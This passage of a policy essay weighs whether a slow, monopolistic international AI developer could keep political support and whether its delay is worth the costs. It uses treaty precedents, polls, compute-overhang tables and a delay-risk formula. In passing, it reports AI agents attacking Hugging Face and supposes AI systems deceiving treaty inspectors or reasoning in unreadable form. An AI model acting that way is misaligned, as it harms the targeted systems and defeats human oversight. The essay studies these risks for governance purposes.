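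The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has lasted. Its members agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and have eliminated about 99 per cent of them. Every member of the United Nations has joined. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, which gave the industry a reason to stop fighting the agreement. Rich countries paid poor ones to switch, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed outside. Members also review the evidence regularly and can tighten limits on chemicals already covered without negotiating a new treaty.

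Giving up those chemicals was fairly cheap, and no government hoped to dominate the world by making them in secret. START also demanded less than a slow AI programme would, because few voters feel the loss of a warhead. Four cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but START's three decades suggest that a 20-year agreement between rivals is possible. The Iran deal and the moratorium suggest that such an agreement would need a firmer legal basis than one leader's signature or a shared promise.

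### Opinion and governments in late 2026

A slow programme would start with public opinion on its side in America. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, 64 per cent of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), the pollsters' own account, adds that eight in ten want the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

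Only about half of those polled thought it highly important for the government to promote technological innovation, and slightly fewer thought it highly important to compete with China. The usual argument against slowing down, that China would get ahead, therefore concerns fewer people than the usual argument for slowing down. But about three-quarters of Democrats said that AI was developing too fast, compared with only half of Republicans. If that gap grows, each change of party in the White House could threaten the programme.

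People can also say that AI is developing too fast without giving anything up. In a separate survey, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026), Americans wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it, and were optimistic about scientific advances. These views fit MacAskill's short pauses better than they fit a developer that releases nothing for 20 years.

In a third poll, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 57 per cent of Americans called AI bad for society, but 50 per cent called it good for them personally. A politician who promised to restore a useful product could therefore win votes from people who distrust the technology. About two-thirds opposed building new data centres in America, so limits on computing power would have local supporters whether or not people were worried about superintelligence.

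The American government's position has quickly moved the other way. In July 2026, Axios reported that the Trump administration had only just come around to the idea of AI safety. By October, Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH. The Los Angeles Times reports that he opposes slowing down because he fears China would gain an advantage. It also reports that 67 per cent of Americans disapprove of how he has handled AI.

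In September, Trump met technology leaders at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. The Associated Press reported that the voluntary agreement provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. These measures slow a company down only if it chooses to act on what it learns from them. The same month, Reuters reported that America and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. The two governments also planned a channel for warning each other about incidents. Talks could lead to a deal, but neither government has promised to limit the pace of development. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the AI Futures Project puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20 per cent.

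### Whether accidents create support for caution

Many supporters of slowing down expect accidents to help convince others. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 tests this idea, because it was serious and widely reported.

The effects inside the industry were quick. In an August interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo described a petition by about 1,000 AI company employees who wanted governments to be able to slow AI development and to coordinate this internationally. He said OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it, though until recently the companies had planned to go as fast as possible. After the attack, he raised his estimate of the chance of Plan A from 15 to 18 per cent and lowered that of an unrestrained race from 30 to 20 per cent.

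OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in the summer. In September, the Associated Press reported a wider pause in training OpenAI's latest models, which the company said would last until it was confident in new safeguards. Anthropic's six-week delay followed in November. These companies paused despite competing with each other, which is evidence that accidents make developers more careful. But they chose the pauses themselves, for weeks at a time, and can end them without anyone's permission.

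The public also seems to have noticed the attack. In the poll that The Pulse of NH reported, 73 per cent said there was a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 65 per cent for job losses and 33 per cent for human extinction. A single poll cannot show how much of this concern the attack caused. The president became more hostile to slowing down in the months after the attack.

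Caution after an accident can last if governments write it into rules that many people have the power to defend. Japan shut down all its nuclear reactors within 14 months of the Fukushima accident in 2011. The government was promoting nuclear power again by 2022, but strict safety rules, lawsuits and the need for local consent kept most reactors closed, and only 14 had restarted by the end of 2024. If a ban on rival AI developers passed, the courts and legislators who could have blocked it might make it just as hard to repeal.

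A careful sole developer would have few accidents, so people would have few reminders of why it was careful. A serious accident could easily count against it. Voters might conclude that AI is dangerous and the ban on other developers should stay, or they might conclude that the people they trusted with a monopoly were incompetent and someone else should be allowed to try.

### What a collapse would leave behind

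Davidson criticises Plan A, which holds back improvements in AI software from about 2030 but lets companies build far more computing power. He compares the overhang that builds up under this restriction to dry tinder. In his analogy, the people of a city stop a fire outside the gates, then build large wooden structures to help them study it.

Davidson's figures come from the AI Futures Project. In them, compute grows about fivefold each year from 2030 to 2033, or roughly 100-fold in total, and about another 100-fold by 2040, mostly at a slower rate. Forethought reports the project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The two tenfold increases by 2033 would therefore make it 25 times faster (5 × 5), and the four by 2040 would make it 625 times faster, which Davidson rounds to 600. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a lower figure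 of about three times for each tenfold increase. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take the following times.

| Growth in compute since 2030 | If each tenfold increase makes it three times faster | If each tenfold increase makes it five times faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 1 year |
| 10-fold | 4 months | 10 weeks |
| 100-fold (Plan A in 2033) | 6 weeks | 2 weeks |
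| 10,000-fold (Plan A in 2040) | 4 to 5 days | 14 hours |

The last row is hard to believe. A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* on LessWrong pointed out that some experiments take a week however many chips a laboratory has. If a tenth of the year is waiting that more chips cannot shorten, the explosion would take at least about five weeks. At Davidson's higher estimate, it would take seven weeks in 2033 and a little over five in 2040, so most of the time would be lost in the first three years. Even so, five weeks is far less time than governments took to negotiate any of the agreements described above.

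Under Plan A, an international body decides which published methods are too dangerous to use. These banned methods also accumulate, and a country that broke the deal could use all of them at once. The number of companies and countries with enough chips and knowledge to start an intelligence explosion grows during the 2030s as well, so each has more reason to fear that another will go first. These changes make a collapse of the deal both more likely and more dangerous.

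How much harm the deal's collapse would do depends on what would have happened without the deal. Davidson observes that if an intelligence explosion was already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster cannot add much risk. But if the risk of extinction was 10 per cent, and a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, a deal that supplied the missing compute and then collapsed could be much worse than no deal.

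### Destroying the data centres

The AI Futures Project proposes making the new data centres easy to destroy. America would build its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. Each government would also hold switches that could disable the other's chips. If the deal broke down, both would lose what they had built since signing it and return to roughly the compute they had before. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that frightened governments might fire missiles at each other's data centres anyway, and that an agreed method of destroying them would be less likely to start a world war.

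Davidson doubts that either side could act in time. If an explosion takes two weeks, a few days' delay in detecting it may be too long. A cheating government could copy its best models elsewhere just before it lost its data centres. It might also have millions of expert-level AI systems looking for ways to deceive the inspectors.

He is more doubtful that a government would act at all. Under nuclear deterrence, each side holds its fire because it expects retaliation. A government that destroyed its rival's data centres would likewise expect to lose its own, which would discourage it from punishing a cheat. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the rival could quickly rebuild. By then, this would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

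China would have a further reason to hesitate. In Plan A's figures for 2040, China has 20 per cent of the world's compute and America has 35 per cent. Both also store some older chips that would survive the destruction, and America's share of those is ten times China's. If America cheated and China responded as planned, China's compute would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth.

Davidson suggests giving highly reliable AI systems the power to bomb data centres without human approval once the tinder has grown large enough. This would make the threat more credible. But a false alarm could destroy most of the world's economy, and before knowing how to align AI, people would have given it control of a devastating weapon.

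### Leaving less to burn

Davidson would rather begin by banning the construction of new chips and factories, and improve AI slowly through better methods. If support then collapsed, nobody would have 100 times as much hardware as when the ban began. He accepts that better methods leak to covert projects more easily than chips do. He also thinks this kind of progress is probably less safe, because a developer short of compute may turn from large models that write out their reasoning in words to smaller ones that reason in a form people cannot read.

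He is unsure which approach is safer overall, but gives a good reason for limiting hardware first: the world can build more chips later if it needs them, but would find it very hard to give up a vast stock. One reader replied to Forethought that progress in methods is much less predictable than progress in hardware, since somebody might discover a new kind of AI that needs far less data and learns continually. The reader also thought that America and China would find it harder to agree on which research to allow than to count chips.

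Governments could also halt both. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the MIRI team, proposes doing this in stages. The stock of chips would then shrink as old ones failed. But this option would give people the fewest new benefits from AI, which is why the AI Futures Project thinks a full shutdown would be unstable. Mowshowitz summarises its view as a need to keep moving forward and to give people some benefit along the way.

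Measures that make a collapse less harmful, such as limiting hardware growth, can also make it more likely. As an invented example, suppose that a programme with no hardware growth has a 75 per cent chance of collapsing, and that 40 per cent of collapses end in catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe by this route is 30 per cent. If hardware growth means that 60 per cent of collapses end in catastrophe, the extra support it brings must cut the chance of collapse to below 50 per cent to reduce the overall risk.

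### How much tinder a sole developer would leave

A monopoly on developing advanced AI does not by itself stop the world's stock of chips from growing. Under MAGIC's rules, companies could still run existing models for customers, and would want chips to do so. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo thinks even AI frozen at today's capabilities would, over the next 20 years, change the world as much as the internet did. Demand for chips could therefore stay high long after the ban began.

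The world's compute would probably not grow as it does in Plan A. In that scenario, AI systems and robots do most of the world's work by the mid-2030s, which creates demand for chips and provides the labour to make them. A sole developer that held back such systems would also hold back much of that growth. If the world's compute grew only tenfold before a collapse, the table suggests that a one-year explosion would shrink to between ten weeks and four months. That is much worse than a year, but it would give governments some time to react.

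Regulators could also make some of the chips harder to misuse. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that a data centre with slow connections between its chips would be very inefficient for training models but could still serve customers. However, technicians can replace the cables, and a data centre built to run models could run many automated AI researchers.

A collapse would also leave fewer groups able to start an explosion. In Plan A, many companies have advanced models and know the latest methods, while under a monopoly only the sole developer does, unless somebody has stolen them. But because everything is in one institution, the country that hosted the laboratory could seize its models, its unpublished methods and many of its staff in a day if the members quarrelled. That country would begin the next race far ahead of the other members, and they would know this long before any quarrel.

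After dry tinder, the objection that concerns Davidson most is that Plan A lets China nearly catch up with America in compute and methods, so a breakdown would leave China in a much stronger position than it has today. An American president who expected the deal to fail might leave early, while America was still ahead. If Chinese scientists worked inside a sole developer, its American founders could reason the same way.

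A sole developer with voting rules, like MacAskill's, has one political advantage over the AI Futures Project's Plan A, because it has a way to settle an argument before a member decides to leave. A critic of Plan A argues that it contains only half a deal, because it explains how governments would see what AI companies were doing but gives them no procedure for deciding what to allow.

### Designs meant to keep support

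Useful products would give people a reason to defend the developer. It could release systems for diagnosing disease, designing materials or finding faults in software long before it knew how to build superintelligence safely. Eight in ten Americans want their government to protect workers, so a tool that helps nurses would win more support than one that replaces accountants, even if the second earned more money. Keeping to a few such tools would also require far fewer chips than Plan A's transformation of the whole economy.

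Sharing the returns could win over people who have no use for the products. Under Plan A, every American receives a citizen's dividend that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, both adjusted for very large falls in prices. *Introducing Plan A* also promises other countries data centres, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. A slow developer could not afford anything similar, because it would release too little to earn the money. Even $1,000 a year for each American would cost about $340 billion.

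Such payments can be very durable. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-revenue fund since 1982, and politicians who cut it risk a backlash from voters. But the dividend also gave Alaskans a financial stake in oil. Plan A ties its dividend to the amount of compute in the world, so voters would lose some of this income if their government limited chips, and most of it if the government carried out its threat to destroy the data centres. A sole developer could avoid this by funding a benefit that doesn't grow with compute, such as free medicines developed with its systems.

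Companies and investors would need a separate offer, because they would lose the most at the start. Hiring existing companies as contractors, as MacAskill proposes, would let some of the most likely opponents benefit from the programme. But it would also give them a commercial reason to want larger contracts, and so a faster programme.

Whether a slow programme keeps its support depends on its legal form as well as money. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he may have been wrong to write a scenario in which America does almost nothing important until it has a deal with China. He now thinks domestic regulation should come first, partly because there is already demand for it. A ban passed by Congress would also be harder to abandon than the Iran deal, since a new president could not repeal it alone.

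Fixed review dates give dissatisfied members something to wait for. Intelsat, which MacAskill uses as a model, began in 1964 under temporary agreements that called for a conference in 1969, and its members replaced them with a permanent agreement in 1971. At each review of a slow programme, members could ask whether the past few years of alignment research had found anything to justify going faster, slower or on to the next system. *Introducing Plan A* argues that the whole programme should aim to finish within a decade or two, because an agreement that does nothing for fifty years will probably fall apart.

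The date of a review matters less than what happens if the review fails. New START ended because it expired without a replacement, and the Iran deal's expiry dates gave its opponents an argument for leaving. By contrast, the Montreal Protocol stays in force while its members argue about changes. The ban on other developers should likewise continue unless a large majority votes to end it. Holding a review in the year after each American presidential election would give every new president an early chance to change the terms without withdrawing.

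## What is lost while the world waits

A sole developer could keep its monopoly and its political support for 20 years and still do more harm than good by going slowly. While it waits, people die of diseases that advanced AI might have cured, and the world stays exposed to pandemics and cyberattacks that AI might have helped stop. The fifth premise is that these losses are smaller than the ones that going slowly prevents.

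### Risk from moving and risk from staying put

Transition risk and background risk correspond to what Nick Bostrom called step risk and state risk in *Superintelligence* (2014). The EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk* uses asteroids to explain state risk. If nobody can deflect asteroids, one is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is one more year in which it could happen. A step risk arises only from moving to a new state, and taking longer over the move does not generally increase it.

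Suppose background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, which adds up to 1 per cent over ten years, 2 per cent over 20 and nearly 10 per cent over a century. Suppose also that building a new kind of AI has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. That chance is the same in 2050 as in 2030, unless somebody has used the time to make the system safer.

If 20 years of alignment research cut the transition risk from 10 per cent to 5, the chance of avoiding both kinds of catastrophe rises from 90 per cent to 93. If research cuts the risk only to 9 per cent, the chance falls to 89 per cent, and the world would do better not to wait. These figures assume that advanced AI would remove all background risk on arrival. If it would remove only half, waiting 20 years for that one-point improvement leaves the chance of avoiding both about the same as not waiting.

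Human-made risks do not all come from transitions. Most of the risk from nuclear weapons, for example, now comes from living with them year after year. The entry on the distinction is therefore too quick to infer, from human-made risks being much greater than natural ones, that most of the danger to humanity's survival comes from transitions. Still, there are reasons to think that AI's transition risk is larger than the background risk. Bostrom thought so in 2014, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's discussion of his book. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if governments adopt Plan A. At 0.1 per cent a year, background risk would take about 160 years to add up to that.

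But background risk may rise from 0.1 per cent. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander lists dangers that AI might save people from, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics and mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of normal biological molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise). He is much less worried about these than about dangerous AI over the next five years. But he expects the balance to shift during a long delay, because alignment research makes AI safer while the other dangers grow.

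### Growth as a way out of danger

Economists have developed the most careful argument for hurrying. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts with a model in which the yearly chance of a civilisation-ending catastrophe depends on how advanced technology is. The total risk depends on the area under the curve of that chance over time. A sudden ten-year leap in technology removes ten years from the curve, so nobody has to live through the dangers of those years. The yearly risk may jump when the leap happens, which would alarm people, but the dangerous period ends sooner.

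The argument works only if the yearly risk of catastrophe eventually falls towards zero, in which case going faster brings the safe period closer. If the risk never falls that far, catastrophe is certain eventually, and going faster cannot make it more likely. Standing still for ever also makes catastrophe certain, because even a small yearly risk adds up without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. Life might be safer for a while, but people would have to get through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and if such shocks kept happening, they would presumably fail at some point.

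One reason to expect the curve to fall is that people give up more of their income to reduce risk as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. The yearly risk then rises at first and later falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the pattern some economists see in pollution, which increases as poor countries industrialise and decreases once people can afford clean air.

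In their formula, the yearly risk is proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology and x is the share of potential output that people consume instead of giving it up for safety. In their simulation, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling A doubles the risk, while halving the consumed share cuts it to a quarter. A society that doubles its output and spends the whole gain on safety therefore consumes as much as before and faces half the risk. In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if β is greater than α and the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer.

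The simulation sets the present risk at 0.1 per cent a year, a figure Trammell and Aschenbrenner take from the economist Nicholas Stern. In the simulation, the risk begins to fall about 25 years from now, and humanity's chance of long-term survival is about 65 per cent. Advancing all technology by ten years today would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

This gain is modest, and so is the loss from a temporary pause. If all technology stood still for ten years at a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of survival would fall by between 0.6 and 0.7 percentage points. Suppose that advanced AI then adds a transition risk of 10 per cent, which the simulation leaves out. If alignment researchers used the ten years to cut that risk to 9 per cent, they would make up for the loss. A sole developer would delay only one technology, so a smaller reduction should be enough.

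### When the new technology is the danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result applies when every technology speeds up equally. In one of their examples, the policies and tools that promote safety instead improve on a fixed schedule, however fast other technology advances. A large enough acceleration can then reduce the chance of survival to zero. Some alignment research may also be hard to speed up, since a three-month experiment still takes three months when the developer is building new systems twice as fast.

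The model also assumes that the danger comes from having a technology, whereas much of the danger from advanced AI comes from building it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also model this case, making yearly risk proportional to the speed of development raised to a power, ζ. If a developer doubles its speed, it spends half as long passing through any range of capabilities, and its total risk is multiplied by 2^(ζ − 1). If ζ is 1, the yearly risk doubles but the time halves, so the total stays the same. If ζ is 2, perhaps because hurried staff miss more faults, the total doubles. If ζ is one half, the total falls by about 30 per cent.

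Speed looks better under an ideal safety policy. With the values in the simulation, a brief acceleration then lowers the total risk unless ζ is above 5, provided that society has already begun to make sacrifices for safety. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates this effect, because in it, one safety measure can cover many experiments. Monitoring sewage for new viruses does protect against every laboratory in the area, but each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. Testing AI systems is more like buying safety equipment, because each new system needs fresh tests.

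Policy may also be far from ideal. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a lack of coordination could stop people from putting more effort into safety as the danger grows. It also identifies a problem specific to AI. If developers lock in a powerful system's values before anyone recognises the risk, the necessary measures may never follow. A country can clean up its polluted rivers when it gets richer, but people who have lost control of a superintelligence may not get the chance to correct their mistake.

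The timescale is another difficulty. In the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an earlier version of the argument, one reader asked why many of its graphs covered hundreds of years when people who worry about AI usually talk about 20 to 100 years. If dangerous systems could arrive within ten years, 25 years is too late for the risk to start falling, unless AI itself makes the world rich much sooner.

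The latest version of the argument, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), is more favourable to growth than earlier ones. It concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. But according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog's commentary on the paper, faster growth increases transition risk if the danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. 2PM nevertheless treats the paper as a case against slowing down in general, and advises executives to outrun risk.

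The 2024 version does not support such broad advice. It accepts measures against risk when they are sufficiently targeted and do little to slow technology in general. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) goes further, arguing that standard economic models suggest safety deserves more weight than faster growth, other things being equal. The growth argument is therefore a good argument against stopping all technology for ever. Its strength against a sole developer temporarily delaying one dangerous technology depends on how much protection that technology would have provided.

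### A head start for cyber defenders

Advanced AI can find flaws in software that attackers could use to break in. If the software's maintainers find a flaw first, they can repair it, and nobody can then use it against an updated machine. An attacker who finds it first can use it until somebody notices. Giving both sides the same system at the same time favours the attacker at first, because an attack may need only one flaw while the maintainers have to repair them all. A head start lets the maintainers find and repair flaws before anyone else has the system.

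In 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders, and OpenAI gave users different levels of access to the cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra. Lohn described to the congressional commission a backlog of thousands of newly discovered flaws, which suggests that AI can now find flaws faster than people can repair them. The number of flaws discovered does not show how many attacks the restrictions prevented. Both companies had rivals working on similar models, which limited how long any head start for defenders could last. A sole developer could give defenders much more time, provided it kept its monopoly.

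Maintainers' head start over an illicit competitor equals the developer's lead minus the time it keeps a finished system to itself. Suppose that a new system can find 1,000 serious flaws, that maintainers can repair 100 a month, and that the competitor will have a similar system in 24 months. If the developer spends six months on tests and then gives the system to maintainers, they have an 18-month head start and need only ten months of it. If it waits 20 months, they have four months, and 600 flaws are still open when the competitor arrives. If it waits 30 months, the competitor has six months to exploit all 1,000 flaws before maintainers get the system.

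The WannaCry computer worm shows the value of a head start and how one can be wasted. America's National Security Agency (NSA) had found a flaw in Microsoft's Windows and reportedly used it for spying for more than five years without telling the company. Thieves obtained the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw. Microsoft released a repair in March 2017, the thieves published the tool in April, and in May somebody used it to spread WannaCry to more than 200,000 computers worldwide. English hospitals had to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. The repair protected those who had installed it, but owners had had less than two months to do so. If the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it, they would have had years to install a repair.

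Not building a system has a different effect from hiding a finished one. If nobody has an AI that can find 1,000 new flaws, neither defenders nor attackers can use it. Defenders lose only protection against attacks that people can carry out without such a system, including attacks with the open-weight models already available. They lose much more if an illicit competitor builds the system first, because they would then face a new kind of attack unprepared.

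Defenders can also do a great deal with existing AI. The American defence research agency DARPA ran a contest that ended in August 2025. In it, automated systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and correctly repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software. A sole developer that paused for ten years could spend some of that time helping maintainers use systems like these and install the repairs.

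### What biological defence needs from AI

Moderna and American government scientists settled on the design of their Covid-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. The first volunteer received it in March, and American regulators authorised it in December. Faster design could have saved a few days at most. Testing the vaccine and preparing to manufacture it took the other 11 months, and more factories and plans for rapid trials could have shortened that work without any advance in AI.

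Monitoring does not have to wait for advanced AI either. In 2022, British scientists repeatedly found poliovirus in London's sewage, and the health authorities offered every child in the city aged one to nine an extra dose of vaccine. Better masks and cleaner indoor air would also protect people from new pathogens, even ones nobody had identified yet. Researchers could keep using existing models throughout a pause for tasks such as predicting the shapes of proteins.

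Some biological defences probably would benefit from much more capable AI, and a slow developer would delay those benefits. Such AI might design a drug that works against whole families of viruses, or find a treatment for an engineered pathogen unlike anything in nature. It might also predict side effects well enough for regulators to accept shorter trials, although they would still need evidence that the predictions were reliable.

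The same advances could help attackers. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a note by MacAskill, counts language models that can give instructions for making biological weapons among the most dangerous kinds of AI. Suppose such a model raises the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic from 0.1 per cent to 0.3 per cent, and AI-designed drugs then lower it to 0.2 per cent. The drugs are valuable, but people are still less safe than they were before the model. Anyone who counts protection from pandemics among the losses from delay should subtract the danger that AI would have added.

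### Cures and incomes

The medical losses could be much larger. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), which counts only people now alive, points out that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, or 62 million a year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent half of these deaths, and a year's delay in building it meant a year's delay in preventing them, about 31 million more people would die for each year of waiting.

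Each additional percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to about 82 million expected deaths among people alive today. Ignoring how long each person would otherwise have lived, a year's delay is worth the loss of 31 million lives if it reduces the risk of extinction by at least 0.4 percentage points. A short pause could easily achieve that if researchers found a serious fault, but the tenth year of a pause might not if they had run out of useful experiments. Somebody who also cares about future generations would accept a longer delay, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

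The figure of 31 million is probably too high for the first years after AI arrives, because new treatments have to go through trials and poor countries often get them late. Malaria still kills about 600,000 people a year, although bed nets and drugs could prevent most of those deaths. A government that wanted to save lives during a pause could start there. But this does little for somebody dying of a disease that has no treatment, and that person's death should be counted as a loss caused by waiting.

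Economic losses also accumulate. If advanced AI would raise the world's growth rate from 3 per cent a year to 5, a ten-year delay would leave the economy about 17 per cent smaller than it would otherwise have been, for as long as the faster growth lasts. The loss could be far larger in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where the economy grows by about 85 per cent in 2032–33 even with a slowdown, according to Rodriguez and Cox. If that forecast is even roughly right, a sole developer that released almost nothing in the 2030s would be withholding an enormous amount of wealth.

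Alexander argues that the hopes and fears about AI largely depend on the same assumption, that it will soon be powerful. If AI is powerful enough to threaten humanity in the next few years, a slower path could still cure cancer by 2035, well before most people expect a cure. If it is on course to produce only a few useful inventions in the 2040s, neither the danger nor the loss from delay is very large. Critics of going slowly therefore can't consistently dismiss the danger on the grounds that AI will be weak while counting miracle cures among the losses. They could instead say that AI will be powerful and easy to align, in which case each year of delay would be a terrible waste.

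But Alexander's cure by 2035 depends on companies using very capable AI in the early 2030s, under a limit that rises each year. ControlAI's 20-year delay would rule out a cure by that date unless narrower systems could do the same work.

### Holding back only some kinds of AI

MacAskill responds to the objection that slowness wastes AI's benefits by proposing to go slowly only with the most dangerous capabilities. He calls this differential AI development, and Forethought describes the note that sets it out as work in progress. He worries most about AI's ability to do AI research, because it could start an intelligence explosion in which a small lead becomes a decisive advantage.

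He would therefore give the international project a monopoly only on training runs that are above the compute limit and are meant to produce AI that can meaningfully automate machine-learning research or chip design, or that can create potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could train other large models. In one version, they would need permission, which the project would grant to trusted companies that accepted oversight. In a riskier version, they would need no permission, but it would be illegal to build a large system that significantly improved the automation of AI research.

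Only a few companies can afford such large training runs, so MacAskill thinks inspectors could watch them closely. Inspectors could test a model's capabilities regularly during training, or the project could place its own supervisors inside each company. He accepts that nobody can define the banned capabilities precisely, but compares the rule to laws against financial fraud, which courts enforce without a list of every possible fraud.

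Governments would also speed up the capabilities that help people deal with rapid change. MacAskill's examples include AI that forecasts events, analyses policies, helps people think through ethical questions, and finds agreements that would benefit both sides of a dispute. He suggests that governments offer subsidies and prizes to companies that develop these tools, or promise to buy a system once it reaches a certain standard. Some of these tools would be worth sharing with an opponent. If America and a rival both had AI good at finding mutually beneficial treaties, both would gain.

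This approach would recover part of what a slow developer loses, and it would weaken the motive to break the ban. It is least convincing when the capabilities it tries to separate depend on one another. The Claude model that did alignment research for Chen and colleagues was a general model that could also write ordinary software. A model that can forecast how fast AI will progress may also be useful for speeding it up. One reader of MacAskill's note asked how anyone could draw a clear line around AI that does AI research. MacAskill warns that outsiders might give a permitted model banned abilities with a little extra training. He would accept slightly more danger from these gaps in return for the benefits.

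MAGIC's restrictions would cover general-purpose systems and large training runs, leaving narrow systems legal for everyone. Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to begin with narrow scientific work too. They expect its first results to extend the achievements of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and they mention treatments for cancer and ageing. MAGIC would share the results with all member states, at little or no extra cost for each additional country. It would move on to general-purpose systems only if it judged its narrow ones sufficiently safe.

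The two designs would treat some systems very differently.

| System | Under MAGIC | Under MacAskill's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Small model that reads medical scans | Anyone may build it | Anyone may build it |
| Large general model for forecasting | Only MAGIC may build it | Companies may build it under oversight |
| Large model that automates AI research | Only MAGIC may build it | Only the project may build it |
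| Small model that helps design pathogens | Below the compute limit | Below the compute limit |
| Large model that finds software flaws | Only MAGIC may build it | Unclear |

MAGIC's rule is easier to enforce, because inspectors can measure a training run more easily than judge its purpose. But it gives up more benefits, since forecasting and negotiation tools would have to wait until MAGIC was ready to build general-purpose systems. Neither compute limit would cover the small pathogen model, so governments would need separate laws on biological research under either design.

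### A system that finds software flaws

A large model that finds software flaws is a hard case for MacAskill's proposal because it could be used equally well to protect hospitals and power grids or to shut them down. Finding flaws requires understanding large amounts of code and testing ideas about how a program might fail, and these skills are also useful for AI research. A company could honestly say it was building a defensive tool and still end up with a system that helped to automate its own engineers' work.

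It is therefore more useful to decide who may run the system and what may leave the laboratory than to classify the system as helpful or dangerous. The sole developer could keep the system and send each maintainer a private report of the flaws in its own software, with a suggested repair for each. Maintainers would get most of the benefit without having a model that they could lose to thieves or retrain for other purposes. This fits MAGIC's practice of checking results before sharing them, and would also let the developer repair the software that protects its own laboratory.

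The service would have to be quick, because a review board that took a year over each report would use up the head start, just as a developer that kept the system secret would. The developer might also have to pay for repairs, because volunteers with little time maintain some very widely used software. Old medical equipment and factory controls would remain a problem, since owners often cannot update them without replacing the machine.

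Member states' intelligence agencies could be the greatest obstacle to repairing the flaws. Each would want to see the list before the maintainers did, and some would ask the developer to leave the most useful flaws unrepaired so that they could spy on other countries. The NSA had kept the flaw that WannaCry exploited secret for this purpose. The founding treaty could prevent this by requiring the developer to report every flaw directly to the people who can repair it. If the treaty allowed exceptions, an illicit competitor with a similar system could find the same flaws and use them against the countries that had asked to leave them unrepaired.

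## How slow a sole developer should be

If each of the five premises is partly true, waiting makes a sole developer's system safer but also exposes the world to other dangers. A simple model shows what determines how long the developer should wait.

### The delay model

Let r be the transition risk if the developer built its system today. Let k be the number of years of work that would cut this risk by a factor of about 2.7, and let b be the risk that each year of waiting adds. After a wait of t years, the total risk is

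r·exp(−t/k) + b·t.

If r is 20 per cent and k is ten years, the transition risk falls to 7.4 per cent after ten years and 2.7 per cent after 20. The early years remove the most risk, while every year of waiting adds the same amount. The developer should therefore build its system when another year would add as much risk as it removed. This happens after

t = k·ln(r/(b·k)) years,

or immediately if the formula gives zero or less. With r at 20 per cent, the best delays are as follows.

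| Yearly risk from waiting (b) | Fast safety work (k = 5) | Medium (k = 10) | Slow (k = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 15 years | 23 years | 32 years |
| 0.5% | 10 years | 14 years | 14 years |
| 1% | 7 years | 7 years | No delay |
| 2% | 3 years | No delay | No delay |

If waiting is fairly safe, slow progress on safety is a reason to wait longer. But if waiting is dangerous, slow progress can justify not waiting at all, because each year of safety work removes less risk than the wait adds.

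With k at 10, doubling the starting risk r from 20 to 40 per cent lengthens the best delay by only seven years. Small errors in timing add little risk. If b is 0.5 per cent, waiting 14 years reduces the total risk from 20 per cent to 12, and waiting ten or 20 years instead adds less than one percentage point. Even the best delay leaves a transition risk of b × k, which is 5 per cent in this case.

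In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) compared the same two kinds of risk. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also concluded that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even greater risks, which is worrying if such people run the developer.

### What makes waiting dangerous

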